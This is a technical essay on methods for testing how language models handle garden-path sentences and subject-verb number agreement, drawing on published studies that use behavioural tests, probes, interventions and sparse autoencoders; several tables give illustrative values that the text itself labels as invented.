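Some models tend to answer yes whatever the question. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) asked four models of about 7 billion parameters whether sentences were ambiguous. One model, Gemma, said yes almost every time. It scored 52.5% on a fairly balanced set of sentences, the best of the four, but only 26.8% on a set where "no" was usually correct. A bias like this would look like constant misreading in a test where misreading leads to "yes".

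The remedy is to add questions whose correct answer is yes, such as "Do soldiers live in the complex?", and to vary the wording and order of the answer options, as Karamolegkou and colleagues did. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), an earlier study by the team behind the 31-model comparison, put simple questions of this kind to people. They answered only 37.0% of the questions about whether the man hunted the deer correctly, but 95.4% of simple ones like "Did the deer run into the woods?", so they had been paying attention and could answer questions about the sentences.

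A low score on the controls suggests that the test does not work for that model. Of the 31 models compared, 17 were right less than half the time on the noun-verb controls, which contain no noun-verb ambiguity. A bias towards yes may explain many of these scores, but probably not all. Gemma 27B scored 24% on these controls and only 44% on another type of control where the example answer was yes. It may have given much of its probability to words that were neither the right nor the wrong answer. The formula's result has no clear meaning for such models.

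The question can also suggest the misreading. "Are there complex houses?" contains the phrase a reader is supposed to reject, which appears word for word in the garden-path sentence but not in the control with "housed". A model that answers yes whenever it finds matching words would do worse on the garden-path sentence even if it never read "houses" as a noun. The control cannot remove this effect, so the 35-point gap for GPT-5 may overstate how often it misread the verb.

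A better control would be "This complex houses married soldiers". It keeps "complex" and "houses" together, but "this" rules out reading "houses" as a plural noun. It has the same form as Frazier and Rayner's "this desert trains", and adding an earlier sentence that mentions the complex would address MacDonald's objection. If a model answers correctly with "this" and wrongly with "the", matching words cannot explain the difference.

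The correct answer is open to dispute, because complicated houses exist and the sentence does not deny it. In their earlier study, Amouyal and colleagues concede that the accurate answer to the question about the deer is "not necessarily", although they count only "no" as correct. The researcher could instead ask what the sentence says and offer "it does not say" as an answer.

A paraphrase avoids the yes-or-no format. In the earlier study, the models had to split each sentence in two, for example into "The man hunted" and "The deer ran into the woods". A program checked that "deer" and "hunted" were in different sentences. Almost all the models were right more than 90% of the time on the unambiguous versions and did worse on the garden paths, so the questions were not the only cause of their difficulty. For "The complex houses married soldiers", a paraphrase like "Married soldiers live in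 the complex" would show that the model had read "houses" as a verb, without any mention of complex houses.

Finally, a model's answer may not match its probabilities. Karamolegkou and colleagues note that answering a prompt also requires interpreting the instructions and putting the answer in the right form, so prompting can understate the model's linguistic ability. The remedy is to run all three tests on the same sentences. If "married" is hardly more surprising after "houses" than after "housed", and most continuations treat "houses" as a verb, then a wrong answer probably comes from the question rather than from misreading "houses".

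A model may also show the opposite result without contradiction, favouring the noun reading right after "The complex houses" but still answering correctly because "married soldiers" has changed its reading by then. In the ship sentence, the model has to choose between "has" and "have" right after "drives", before any later words can correct its reading. A correct answer about the finished sentence therefore doesn't rule out that a noun reading caused the agreement error.

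## Testing whether a model takes a phrase as singular or plural

A model can recognise every noun and verb, including words like "drives", and find the right subject, but still choose the wrong verb form because it takes the whole subject as singular when it is plural, or the reverse. Two of the three classes of error that Linzen and colleagues described may be of this kind: compounds like "conservation refugees" and phrases of unclear number like "5 paragraphs". Coordinated subjects raise a similar problem. Each case needs its own test, because the number of the verb depends on something different in each.

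| Subject | What the number of the verb depends on |
|---|---|
| Compound: conservation refugees | the last noun |
| Coordination: the door and the window | the word "and", although both nouns are singular |
| Measure phrase: 5 paragraphs | whether the writer means separate paragraphs or one length |
| Collective noun: committee | the variety of English, and whether the writer means the group or its members |
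| Invariant noun: aircraft | whether the writer means one or several |

Grammar determines whether compounds and most coordinated subjects are singular or plural before the verb appears. It often doesn't for other phrases, so a model that disagrees with the writer about them may have made a reasonable guess.

### Compounds

A model might treat a compound as singular or plural based on its last noun, which is the correct rule, or based on its first. It might choose a plural verb whenever the compound contains a plural noun. Or it might choose the verb by meaning, based on whether the whole phrase refers to one thing or several.

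| | Last noun | First noun | Any plural noun | Whole-phrase meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conservation refugees | plural | singular | plural | plural |
| awards ceremony | singular | plural | plural | singular |
| systems analysts | plural | plural | plural | plural |
| kitchen scissors | plural | singular | plural | singular |

"Systems analysts" can't distinguish the four rules, because they all give the right verb. With "conservation refugees", only the first-noun rule gives the wrong verb. With "awards ceremony", the any-plural rule does too, but the correct rule and the meaning rule still agree. To separate those two, the experimenter needs a compound like "kitchen scissors", which is grammatically plural but refers to one tool.

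The 2016 examples fit both a first-noun rule and a general bias towards the singular. The table also shows that they include no phrase like "awards ceremony", after which the first-noun rule predicts a plural verb and the bias predicts a singular one.

A model may also give each noun some weight instead of following one rule. To measure the weights, the experimenter can compute the plural preference D after each of the four combinations of singular and plural nouns. These values are invented.

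| | Last noun singular | Last noun plural |
|---|---|---|
| First noun singular | award ceremony: −2.0 | award ceremonies: 1.8 |
| First noun plural | awards ceremony: −1.5 | awards ceremonies: 2.3 |

Here a plural last noun adds 3.8 nats and a plural first noun adds 0.5. The model relies mainly on the head, which is the last noun, and the first noun acts as a weak attractor. Under the any-plural rule, D would be low after "award ceremony" and about equally high after the other three phrases, so the effects of the two nouns would not be additive.

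A model could score perfectly on bare compounds by making the verb agree with the most recent noun, because that noun is also the head of the compound. "The conservation refugees in the camp" tests for this, since the head, "refugees", is plural but the most recent noun, "camp", is singular. Testing "The refugees" alone is also useful. If the model chooses a singular verb there too, it is not treating "refugees" as plural, and the error has nothing to do with compounds.

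### Coordination

"The door and the window" is plural even though both nouns are singular. Copying the number of either noun would give the wrong answer, so coordination is a good test of whether a model computes a number for the whole phrase. An, Qian and colleagues (2019) ran this test on five English and four French models in *Representation of Constituents in Neural Language Models*. All were recurrent networks from before transformers became dominant. Some learned from plain text and others from sentences with their grammatical structure marked.

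The English test used 37 sets of sentence beginnings such as "The door and the windows", covering every combination of singular and plural nouns joined by "and" or "or". An and colleagues measured plural preference as the surprisal of the singular verb minus that of the plural verb, in bits instead of nats. The table shows how many of the five English models reliably preferred a plural verb.

| Nouns | With "and" | With "or" |
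|---|---|---|
| the doors, the windows | 5 | 5 |
| the door, the windows | 5 | 5 |
| the doors, the window | 2 | 2 |
| the door, the window | 1 | 0 |

With "and", every row should show 5. With "or", English allows either form, and in experiments by Keung and Staub people preferred to match the nearer noun. The models did roughly that in both columns. An and colleagues conclude that the networks add up the numbers of the parts:

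plural preference ≈ a + b₁ × (first noun plural) + b₂ × (second noun plural)

Each bracket is 1 if the noun is plural and 0 if it is singular, and b₂ is larger than b₁. If a model treated the whole phrase as plural because of "and", a would be clearly positive, and b₁ and b₂ would be close to zero.

The conjunction affected at least one model's choice of verb. The LSTM trained on Wikipedia preferred a plural verb after "the door and the window" and a singular verb after "the door or the window". The nouns are identical, so the difference must come from the conjunction. The French models did better, and all but one preferred a plural verb after two singular nouns joined by "et" ("and"). But they behaved almost the same with "ou" ("or"), so they may have learned to expect a plural after any coordination.

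A lack of coordinated subjects with plural verbs in the training data does not explain the English failures. Three of the five models learned from the Penn Treebank, about a million words of parsed text. By An and colleagues' count, it contains 220 subjects made of two singular nouns joined by "and", and 213 of them take a plural verb. Those examples may have been too few to outweigh the many ordinary subjects in which a singular noun before the verb goes with a singular verb. When the researchers retrained one type of model with an explicit label for coordinated phrases, its preference moved towards plural verbs and the individual nouns had less influence, but it still added up the effects of the phrase's parts.

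A second experiment tested whether the models were just counting plural nouns near an "and". After "I fixed the door and the windows", a following verb has to belong to a new clause, as in "and the windows are still broken", so it should agree with the second noun alone. All the English models preferred the plural when the second noun was plural and the singular when it was singular. An and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks were sensitive to structure. The English results are weaker evidence of this, because a model that simply matched the verb to the nearest noun would produce them too. A model sensitive to structure should also switch to the plural after "I think that the door and the window", where the two nouns form one subject. Only two English models clearly did so, compared with most of the French models.

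The models also failed when the verb came first. "What are the door" needs an "and" to become grammatical, but an "and" after "What is the door" would be ungrammatical. No model assigned "and" significantly lower surprisal after the "are" version than after the "is" version.

An and colleagues did not test people on these sentences, but compared the models with earlier findings that, in people, number seems to pass from the nouns to the phrase and then to the verb. Brehm, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *PIPS*, note that speakers vary between "the name and address is" and "are", and that recent exposure to one pattern makes them more likely to use it. Some of this variation reflects meaning. Speakers use "bread and butter is" when they mean one food and "the bread and the butter are" when they mean two. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is" in both cases, so the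 singular after "bread and butter" is evidence about meaning only if the model switches to "are" after "the bread and the butter".

*Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* (Arehalli and Linzen, 2024) compared "the boy or the girls" with "the boys or the girl" in several LSTMs and GPT-2. All the models gave more plural verbs when the plural noun was nearer the verb, as people do, but the effect was much smaller than in people. The nearer noun therefore affected these models too little with "or", whereas it affected the 2019 models too much with "and". This may be because language models of this size do not distinguish the two conjunctions sharply enough.

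*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) suggests why "the door and the window" might be hard. The three transformers it examined, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, mostly mark plural nouns as plural and treat the singular as the default. Two singular nouns would then carry no mark, and the model would have to create a plural mark when it processes "and". The test sentences contained prepositional phrases and relative clauses, so applying the finding to coordination is conjecture.

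### Collective nouns and notional number

Notional number is whether people think of a phrase as one thing or several, whatever its grammatical form. Arehalli and Linzen illustrate it with an experiment by Humphreys and Bock. "The gang near the motorcycles" suggests a single group, while "the gang on the motorcycles" suggests that each member has a motorcycle. People completed the second phrase with a plural verb more often, even though "gang" is singular in both and both contain the plural noun "motorcycles".

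Brehm and colleagues pooled 50 experiments in which people completed sentence beginnings. The percentages below are for American English. The last column gives the natural logarithm of the odds of a plural verb, calculated from the underlying counts. These log odds are the human counterpart of D.

| Head noun | Nearby noun | Plural verbs | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary singular (key) | singular | 2% | −3.9 |
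| ordinary singular (key) | plural | 14% | −1.8 |
| collective (gang) | singular | 13% | −1.9 |
| collective (gang) | plural | 60% | 0.4 |

In log-odds, a plural noun has nearly the same effect after a collective head (2.3) as after an ordinary one (2.1), although the effect seems far larger after a collective head in percentage points (47 against 12). The 60% figure could therefore come from the separate effects of a collective head and ordinary attraction added together, without any special effect of imagining the members one by one. The comparison between "near" and "on" is better evidence for notional number because the nouns stay the same.

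An influential theory of human agreement, Marking and Morphing, also treats number as a matter of degree. According to Brehm and colleagues, it gives "one key" a value of −1, "the key" 0 and "the keys" 1, and gives notionally plural phrases values in between. It combines the phrase's value with the grammatical number of each noun and converts the total into the probability of a plural verb. Brehm and colleagues point out that the theory fails for coordinated subjects.

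Arehalli and Linzen found no difference between "near" and "on" in their LSTMs or in GPT-2. The models may have had no representation of notional number, or they may have had one that did not affect the verb. Arehalli and Linzen suspect that text alone is a poor source of knowledge about how gangs sit on motorcycles, but they cite evidence that such knowledge may emerge with far more training data. Current models are trained on far more data, so the result may not apply to them.

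Varieties of English differ in how readily they use a plural verb with words like "committee" and "team", and a model's training text mixes these varieties, so even a clear result would not show that a model is right or wrong. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026), a study of New Zealand English, describes the usual rule in standard English as singular for a unit and plural for individuals. An experimenter could place "The team are playing well" or "The team is playing well" before the test sentence and measure how far D shifts after "The committee". The same shift after "The key" would mean that the model was only repeating the number of the earlier verb.

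### Measure phrases

In "5 paragraphs is pretty lengthy", five paragraphs count as one amount, as five dollars do in "five dollars is plenty". Little before the verb suggests this reading. In the original, "The lead is also rather long" comes first, which may hint slightly that the writer is thinking about length, but Linzen and colleagues saw very little in the context to suggest a singular.

Suppose that 10% of the sentences that begin this way continue with a singular verb. A model that always predicts the plural will be right 90% of the time, which is the best any model can do without further information, but it will be wrong on every sentence like the one from Wikipedia. A model that has learned the proportion exactly will have a D of ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. If D is close to this value, the "error" is the best available guess.

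A parsed corpus can supply the real proportion of singular to plural verbs. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) describes how to find the singular cases automatically, by searching for a plural noun with a numeral that is the subject of a singular verb. The same phrases with plural verbs can then be counted for comparison. Each noun should be counted separately, since "five dollars" and "five guests" are unlikely to behave alike.

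A fairer test puts the information before the verb. "An extra five paragraphs" presents the paragraphs as one addition, while "the five paragraphs" suggests separate paragraphs that the reader already knows about. The experimenter then measures how far D shifts between the two phrases instead of counting one verb form as wrong. Comparing "an extra five paragraphs" with "the extra five paragraphs" is better still, because only the article changes.

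The article itself could cause a shift, because "an" usually comes before a singular noun. "A few extra paragraphs" is a suitable control because it also begins with an indefinite article but normally takes a plural verb. These values of D are invented.

| | With "a" or "an" | With "the" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| extra five paragraphs | 0.3 | 1.9 | −1.6 |
| few extra paragraphs | 2.0 | 2.4 | −0.4 |

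The model's log-odds of a singular verb rise by 1.6 nats after "an extra five", but 0.4 nats of that rise also appear in the control. The remaining 1.2 nats multiply the odds of a singular verb by about 3.3, which suggests that the model treats "an extra five paragraphs" more as a single amount.

A phrase that starts with "a" or "an" can still take a plural verb. *A Discerning Several Thousand Judgments* (2023) gives an example that requires the plural, "A delicious four courses were served", and one that requires the singular, "A mere fifty cents sounds reasonable". The study had GPT-3 rate 280 sentences like "A beautiful five days is" in a singular and a plural version. GPT-3 rated the singular higher with nouns of distance and time, and the plural higher with human, object, art and unit-like nouns. This matched several judgments linguists had already published. However, GPT-3's ratings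 were explicit judgments, and a model's next-word probabilities may not match them.

These differences between nouns make the cue-first test stricter. If a model understands measure phrases, "an extra five miles" should move it towards the singular more than "an extra five guests" does. If it only links "an" to singular verbs, both phrases should move it equally. "Paragraphs" could count as objects or as a measure of length, so the experimenter should first collect people's judgments of the exact phrases.

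Solinsky and Pakhomov warn against testing a single pair of verb forms, because the result may reflect something other than number, such as a progressive tense with "is" and "are" or a perfect tense with "has" and "have". They combine 367 pairs into one score instead. For measure phrases, a combined score could hide differences between verbs. "Seems" suits an amount, as in "five paragraphs seems excessive", but "describe" requires reading the phrase as separate paragraphs. Reporting results for each verb would show whether the model makes that distinction.

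### Wrong subject or wrong number

When a model chooses the wrong verb after a long subject, it may have matched the verb to the wrong noun or misjudged whether the right phrase is singular or plural. Testing one phrase in several positions can distinguish these errors. The table uses "conservation refugees" as the test phrase.

| Test | Text | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner | these / this conservation refugees | probability of "refugees" after each determiner |
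| Pronoun | The conservation refugees helped ___ | "themselves" against "itself" |
| Verb directly after the phrase | The conservation refugees ___ | "have" against "has" |
| Verb after added words | The conservation refugees in the camp ___ | "have" against "has" |

The past tense "helped" is useful in the pronoun test because it is the same in the singular and the plural, so it gives the model no hint.

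If the model goes wrong only after "in the camp", it probably assigns the phrase the right number, and "camp" interferes. This is still a realistic possibility for newer models, since von der Malsburg and Padó found such interference in transformers. They found a reliable effect only on the probability of the wrong verb, not on that of the right one. Because D combines the two probabilities, the researcher should also report each one separately.

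If the model fails all four tests, it probably assigns the wrong grammatical number to the phrase itself. But a compound contains another noun that the model could confuse with the head, even when the verb follows directly. Testing "the refugees" alone checks for that. "5 paragraphs" contains no other noun, so a singular or plural verb right after it reflects the number the model assigns to the phrase, together with any general bias.

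A model may also get the determiner and pronoun right but the verb wrong. It then has information about the number of the phrase but does not use it for verb agreement. *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (2020) found a split of this kind with an invented noun, "wuz". After further training on a few sentences in which "the wuz" had to mean several individuals, for example because the wuz made up the majority of a team, models were better at choosing between pronouns like "itself" and "themselves" but hardly any better at choosing the verb. This may be reasonable for some of the sentences, because a singular phrase like "the group" can also make up a majority. Such a sentence shows that the noun is plural in meaning without showing that it takes a plural verb.

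The tests work better for some phrases than for others. "This door and window" is normal English even though the verb should be plural, so a singular determiner is weak evidence that a model takes a coordinated subject as singular. British English also accepts "this committee are", where the determiner agrees with the noun's singular form and the verb with its plural meaning. A mismatch between determiner and verb therefore indicates an error when the noun is "refugees", but not when it is "committee".

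The determiner is most useful with invariant nouns. "This aircraft" needs a singular verb and "these aircraft" a plural one, while "the aircraft" allows both. A model that chooses the right verb after "this" and "these" can combine the noun with its context, and its choice after "the aircraft" shows only which number it expects by default. The 2016 example, "Rabaul-based Japanese aircraft make three dive-bombing attacks", has no determiner. In a full sentence, this suggests a plural, because a single aircraft would normally need "a" or "the". But the example reads like an entry in a chronology, and such entries often leave articles out. An experimenter could test whether a model uses the missing determiner as a clue by comparing its verb choices after "Japanese aircraft" and "The Japanese aircraft", both following ordinary prose and following a list of entries without articles.

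## Looking for the misreading inside the model

In the tests so far, a researcher infers a model's reading of "drives" from the words it produces afterwards. With access to the model's internals, the researcher can also examine the numbers it computes for "drives". The first step is to find out whether these numbers encode the word as a noun or a verb. The second is to change them and see whether the model's choice between "has" and "have" also changes. The procedures for "drives" and "guides" below are proposals. The published experiments mostly concern other properties of words and sentences, but they show how reliable such procedures are.

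### Reading the category of "drives"

A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers, called its state. Each layer computes a word's new state from its old state and the states of earlier words, so the context can gradually change how the model represents the word. The small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, and each state contains 768 numbers.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a state. The simplest kind computes

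P(noun) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the state, w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. The researcher trains the probe on words whose category is certain, then applies it to "drives" in the ship sentence at every layer.

In each of the probe's training examples, the words before "drives" must settle whether it is a noun or a verb, because a model that processes text from left to right computes the state at "drives" without using any later words. "These disk drives" and "this player drives" meet this condition. Both also have a singular noun right before "drives", so the probe can't tell them apart just by whether the previous word is a noun.

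The examples must also include forms without -s. If they all ended in -s, every noun would be plural and every verb singular, so a probe that had learned only number would look like a probe for category. In "this disk drive" and "these players drive", the noun is singular and the verb plural, so including such examples keeps number from predicting category.

In the lowest layer, the state depends almost entirely on the word itself, so the probe can only measure how noun-like "drives" is in general. In higher layers, the context should shift the state towards the verb reading. If misreading causes the agreement error, this shift should be smaller in sentences where the model prefers "have" than in those where it prefers "has". Both groups need to contain the same ambiguous verbs, because otherwise the errors might come from verbs whose forms are more often nouns. An intermediate probe value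 isn't necessarily a mistake, since "player drives" can still be a compound at that point in the sentence.

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) made this kind of comparison for number instead of category. They trained probes to predict whether the main verb should be singular or plural from the states of Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM language model. Probes on the second layer's memory were right 91% of the time when the model had chosen the correct verb and 65% of the time when it had chosen the wrong one.

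Even at the subject, before any attractor had appeared, the probes did worse on the failed sentences, so the attractor was not the only cause of these errors. After the attractor, accuracy on the failed sentences fell below 50%. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the states no longer contained information about number. But with only two possible answers, accuracy reliably below 50% would mean that the states indicated the wrong number. Their test sets had at most about 100 sentences each, so the exact values are uncertain.

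They also found that a probe trained at one position in the sentence often failed at another, because the network encoded grammatical number differently at the subject and at the words after it. A probe that distinguishes noun from verb readings should therefore be trained only on states at the ambiguous word.

### Readable information that the model does not use

A probe with hundreds of weights may find a pattern that the model doesn't use. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* describes the danger that a probe will learn the task itself instead of reading out what the model has computed. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced a check for this called a control task. The researcher gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "drives" might always be A and "paints" always B. The same kind of probe is then trained on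 these labels, which nothing in the model's training would have led it to represent. If the probe learns them about as well as the real categories, its success on the real categories may only reflect how much it can memorise.

Ambiguous words require a different version of this check, because each word form has two labels in the real task. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 78 word forms, such as "walk", that occurred at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb in parsed English text. For the check, they shuffled the noun and verb labels among the uses of each word. In the last layer of two models with 1.3 and 1.4 billion parameters, their probes distinguished noun uses of a word from verb uses with 90% and 94% accuracy. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 51% and 50%. Models of this size therefore represent the category of an ambiguous word in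 a form that a simple probe can read.

The probes did this even though Houghton and colleagues had first removed the difference that nouns and verbs show in general. They describe the average state of word i in category c as a sum of four parts:

average state = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the average over everything, α belongs to the word in both its uses, β belongs to the category, and γ is whatever remains for that word in that category. For "drives", the difference between the noun average and the verb average is then

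[β(noun) − β(verb)] + [γ(drives, noun) − γ(drives, verb)]

The first bracket is the same for every word, and the second is specific to "drives". Across six models, α accounted for 66% to 85% of the variation among the averages, γ for 10% to 25%, and β for less than 10%, so the word-specific part of the noun-verb difference was larger than the shared part. A probe trained only on other words could miss most of what separates the noun "drives" from the verb, so a researcher should also train one on "drives" alone. The study used ordinary corpus sentences and did not test whether the models made agreement errors after these words.

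Even information that passes such a check may not influence the output. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models prompts that assigned "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with filler text in between, and then asked for the value of the first key. When Qwen2.5-3B named the wrong word, a probe on its final layer still recovered the right one in 74% of cases, compared with about 2% by chance.

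"Drives" could be a similar case. The model's internal state at that word might clearly mark it as a verb, while the model gives "have" a higher probability for some other reason. Or the state might mark it as a noun without affecting the next verb.

### Moving "drives" towards the verb side

To find out whether the category affects agreement, the researcher has to change it while leaving the rest of the state alone as far as possible. Subtracting the average state of verb uses from the average state of noun uses gives a direction that points from verbs to nouns. Let u be this direction, scaled to length 1, and let v be the average position of verb uses along it. The state h at the ambiguous word then becomes

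h′ = h − (u · h − v) u

This moves the state to where verbs usually lie along u and changes nothing at right angles to u. The researcher then lets the model continue from h′ and compares the plural preference D before and after the change.

In the invented example with "guides" and "owns", the ambiguous form added 0.8 nats to D, so a complete correction should lower D by the same amount. The intervention might give results like these, which are also invented.

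| Change | Effect on D |
|---|---|
| "guides" moved towards the verb side | −0.7 |
| "guides" moved equally far in random directions, on average | −0.1 |
| "the" before "player" moved by the same amount | 0.0 |
| "owns" moved by the same amount | −0.2 |

The random directions are a control because any large disturbance might weaken the subject's influence and so shift D. Changing another word shows whether the effect depends on the reading of "guides" or would follow from a change anywhere in the sentence. "Owns" is already a verb, so correcting its category should do nothing, and the 0.2 nats it loses must come from some other effect of the direction. Subtracting these 0.2 nats leaves 0.5, a little over 60% of the effect of ambiguity. For this comparison, the researcher should move "owns" by a fixed distance, because setting it to the verb average would hardly move it and the control would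 pass automatically.

Not every fall in D would support the misreading.

| Result | Bearing on the misreading |
|---|---|
| D falls after "guides", hardly at all in the controls | supports it |
| D also rises after "guide" in "The ships that the players guide" | supports it more strongly |
| D falls as much after "owns" as after "guides" | no support, since the direction affects the next verb in some other way |
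| The probe reads "verb" in the errors too, and no change of category moves D | counts against it |

The second result is the most informative because it distinguishes whether u represents category or number. If u represented number, moving the state against u would make any word less plural, and D would fall after both "guides" and "guide". If u represents category, D should fall after "guides" but rise after "guide".

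The last row needs an extra check, because the intervention may fail for a reason unrelated to misreading, such as a badly estimated direction. The researcher can apply the same change to "houses" in "The complex houses". If the intervention works, "married" should become more probable as the next word. If it has no effect there, its lack of effect on "have" is not evidence about misreading. The results of Houghton and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a direction computed from "guides" alone, which would include the word-specific part of the difference.

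A further difficulty is that "drives" is the last word before the predicted verb, so the model calculates the probabilities of the next word from the final state at that position. In the highest layers, the state at "drives" is therefore largely a prediction of what comes next. A probe could separate nouns from verbs there just because different words follow them, and almost any change to the state could directly affect the probability of "have".

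For example, Scott and colleagues swapped the states of an ambiguous word between two contexts that gave it different meanings. Swapping in the early layers transferred 23% to 41% of the ten most probable next words, and swapping in the late layers transferred about 95%. The late figure is almost inevitable when the swapped word is the last one the model has read. Some of the word pairs differ in category as well as meaning, such as "bear" in "the grizzly bear" and in "she couldn't bear", but the published averages combine them with pairs that differ only in meaning, such as the two kinds of bank. For the ship sentence, it would be safer to intervene in the early and middle layers, or to add words, as in "The ship that the player drives every day". The altered state can then reach the next verb only through the states of later words.

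Giulianelli and colleagues carried out an early intervention of this type. They stopped the LSTM right after the subject and used their probe to predict the verb's number. Then they shifted the network's activity slightly to bring this prediction closer to the correct answer, and had the network process the rest of the sentence. In "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". After the change, "suggests" was clearly more probable. Accuracy on the test of Gulordava and colleagues rose from 78.1% to 85.4% for real sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% for nonsense sentences.

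These percentages correspond to three more correct answers out of 41 real sentences and 18 more out of 369 nonsense sentences. The nonsense result is therefore stronger, and it is good evidence that the network used the information the probe found. But it doesn't explain the errors, because the researchers used the correct answer to decide which way to push. Extra information about the subject's number could help the network whatever had gone wrong. The test of "guides" has the same weakness if it only moves the state towards the verb, so the opposite change matters too. Moving "guides" towards the noun side in sentences the model gets right should produce new errors.

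### Features for both readings

A single direction is a crude way to describe a state. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used a finer method, the sparse autoencoder. This is a second, small network that rewrites a state as a long list of features and then rebuilds the state from them:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

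x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is the original state, f the list of features, x̂ the rebuilt state, and the remaining symbols are weights and constants set in training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards an accurate copy but penalises active features, so only a few are above zero for any given word. For Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters, each autoencoder had 32,768 features. People work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it most.

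Hanna and Mueller studied two kinds of garden-path sentence. After "After the politician signed the bill", a comma suggests that the politician signed the bill, and "was" suggests that "the bill" begins a new clause. "The guitarist knew the song" can end with a full stop or continue with "was too long". For each kind, they looked for features that affected the difference between the probabilities of the two continuations. A feature's effect is how much this difference changes when the feature is set to zero. Testing every feature separately would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects from the slope of the difference at several feature values between zero and the actual value.

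This produced 65 features for the sentences with "signed" and 155 for those with "knew". Most were simple word detectors in the lowest layers, including one that responds only to "the". These detectors had some influence on the model's preference, even though "the" fits both readings. In the higher layers, the researchers found features for objects, subjects of embedded clauses and the ends of subordinate clauses, all of which distinguish the two readings. The model therefore relied on a mixture of syntax and cruder associations. If agreement after "drives" works similarly, the errors may come partly from a misread category and partly from an association with the word itself.

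On ambiguous beginnings, features for both readings were active at the same time, with more than half of the features for each reading above zero. Separate probes for sentence structure also gave some probability to both readings in every layer except the last, where the probes worked badly. For "drives", it may therefore be more useful to compare how strongly the noun features are active in the errors and in the correct sentences than to ask which reading the model took.

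To test the features, Hanna and Mueller switched the object features off at the last noun, set the subject features to 2.0 and adjusted the features for the ends of clauses. This reversed the model's preference in the sentences with "signed", and the opposite change reversed it in those with "knew". Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The result held for nearly 8,000 further sentences of each kind. However, 2.0 is well above the average activation of such features on ambiguous sentences, which was between 0.27 and 0.41. The experiment shows that the features can control the preference, but it is less clear how much they contribute at their normal strength.

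Hanna and Mueller also measured how much of the model's behaviour their features account for, using a score called faithfulness:

F = average of [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m compares the two continuations, this time by the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. M is the whole model, C the model with only the chosen features, and ∅ the model with none. A value of 1 would mean the chosen features reproduce the comparison exactly. The 155 features for "knew" gave 0.20, so they recovered about a fifth of the full model's preference. The 65 features for "signed" gave 3.48, so the preference was about three and a half times as strong as in the full model. Hanna and Mueller think the "signed" set lacks many features that push the other way.

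A score far above 1, like one near 0, means that important features are missing from the list, so the model may still use a feature that is not on it. Because F is an average of ratios, a few sentences with very small denominators could also distort it. Reaching a score near 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in the larger Gemma-2-2b, far more than the researchers could label by hand. They claim only to have analysed the most influential features. Whether such a set would also reproduce a model's errors is a separate question.

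For "drives", a researcher could look for features that respond to plural nouns and check whether they are more active before "have" than before "has". Switching them off should lower D. But with a faithfulness as low as 0.20, failing to find a noun feature would be very weak evidence that the model has none.

### A state that later words cannot change

In a left-to-right model, the state of a word depends only on that word and the words before it. In "The complex houses married soldiers", "married" therefore can't change the state the model has already computed for "houses". The states of later words can draw on that earlier state and still reflect the corrected reading. BERT receives the whole sentence at once, so its state for "houses" can also depend on "married".

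A probe at "houses" therefore can't show whether the model eventually interprets the sentence correctly. It may classify the word as a noun even if the model later arrives at the right interpretation. This is less of a problem in the ship sentence, where the agreeing verb comes right after "drives".

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) investigated what happens to the old state in 24 models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. The models read a garden-path sentence and then a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". Ding measured how strongly they preferred to continue with "the baby" as the object of "washed" rather than as the start of a new clause, and compared the results across four versions of the first sentence. Each version begins with "While the man" and ends with "into the woods", and the table gives the words in between.

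| | Without a comma | With a comma |
|---|---|---|
| Verb that can take an object | hunted the deer ran | hunted, the deer ran |
| Verb that cannot | slept the deer ran | slept, the deer ran |

Only the top left version leads the reader to take "the deer" as an object at first. Subtracting the effect of "slept" from that of "hunted", once without the comma and once with it, gives two differences. Comparing them isolates the reading that the reader later abandons, just as comparing "guides" and "owns" in two tenses isolates the ambiguous form.

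Averaged over 22 of the models, the abandoned reading raised the preference for an object by 0.72 nats, which roughly doubles the odds. This was 76% of the effect of a sentence in which "the deer" really is the object, "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods". The effect was positive in all 22 models, both on these sentences and on a second set that Ding had held out, though it was only about half as large on the second set. The held-out set matters because Ding chose the comparison after seeing results from the first two models.

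To find the source of the effect, Ding used activation patching, which replaces an internal state with the one the model computed for another input. In nine models, Ding replaced the states of "the deer" with those from the version with a comma, where "the deer" is clearly a subject. On average, 37% of the effect remained. In the two largest models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, about 1% remained, though the uncertainty extends to just over 20%. Replacing the states of "ran into the woods", computed after the correction, left the effect intact on average. The effect on later text thus came from states computed before the disambiguating word.

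A replacement can also disturb the model because the new states come from a different text. Ding tested this by using states of "the deer" from another context where the phrase was still an object. Between 70% and 111% of the effect remained in seven models, so the replacement itself disturbed them only to a limited extent.

One of Ding's results counts against the single-direction procedure. A linear probe classified "the deer" as an object or a subject with 96% to 99% accuracy in all seven models tested. But moving the states along the direction from objects to subjects removed more of the effect than moving them along random directions in only three of the seven. Ding concludes that the abandoned reading is spread over several directions.

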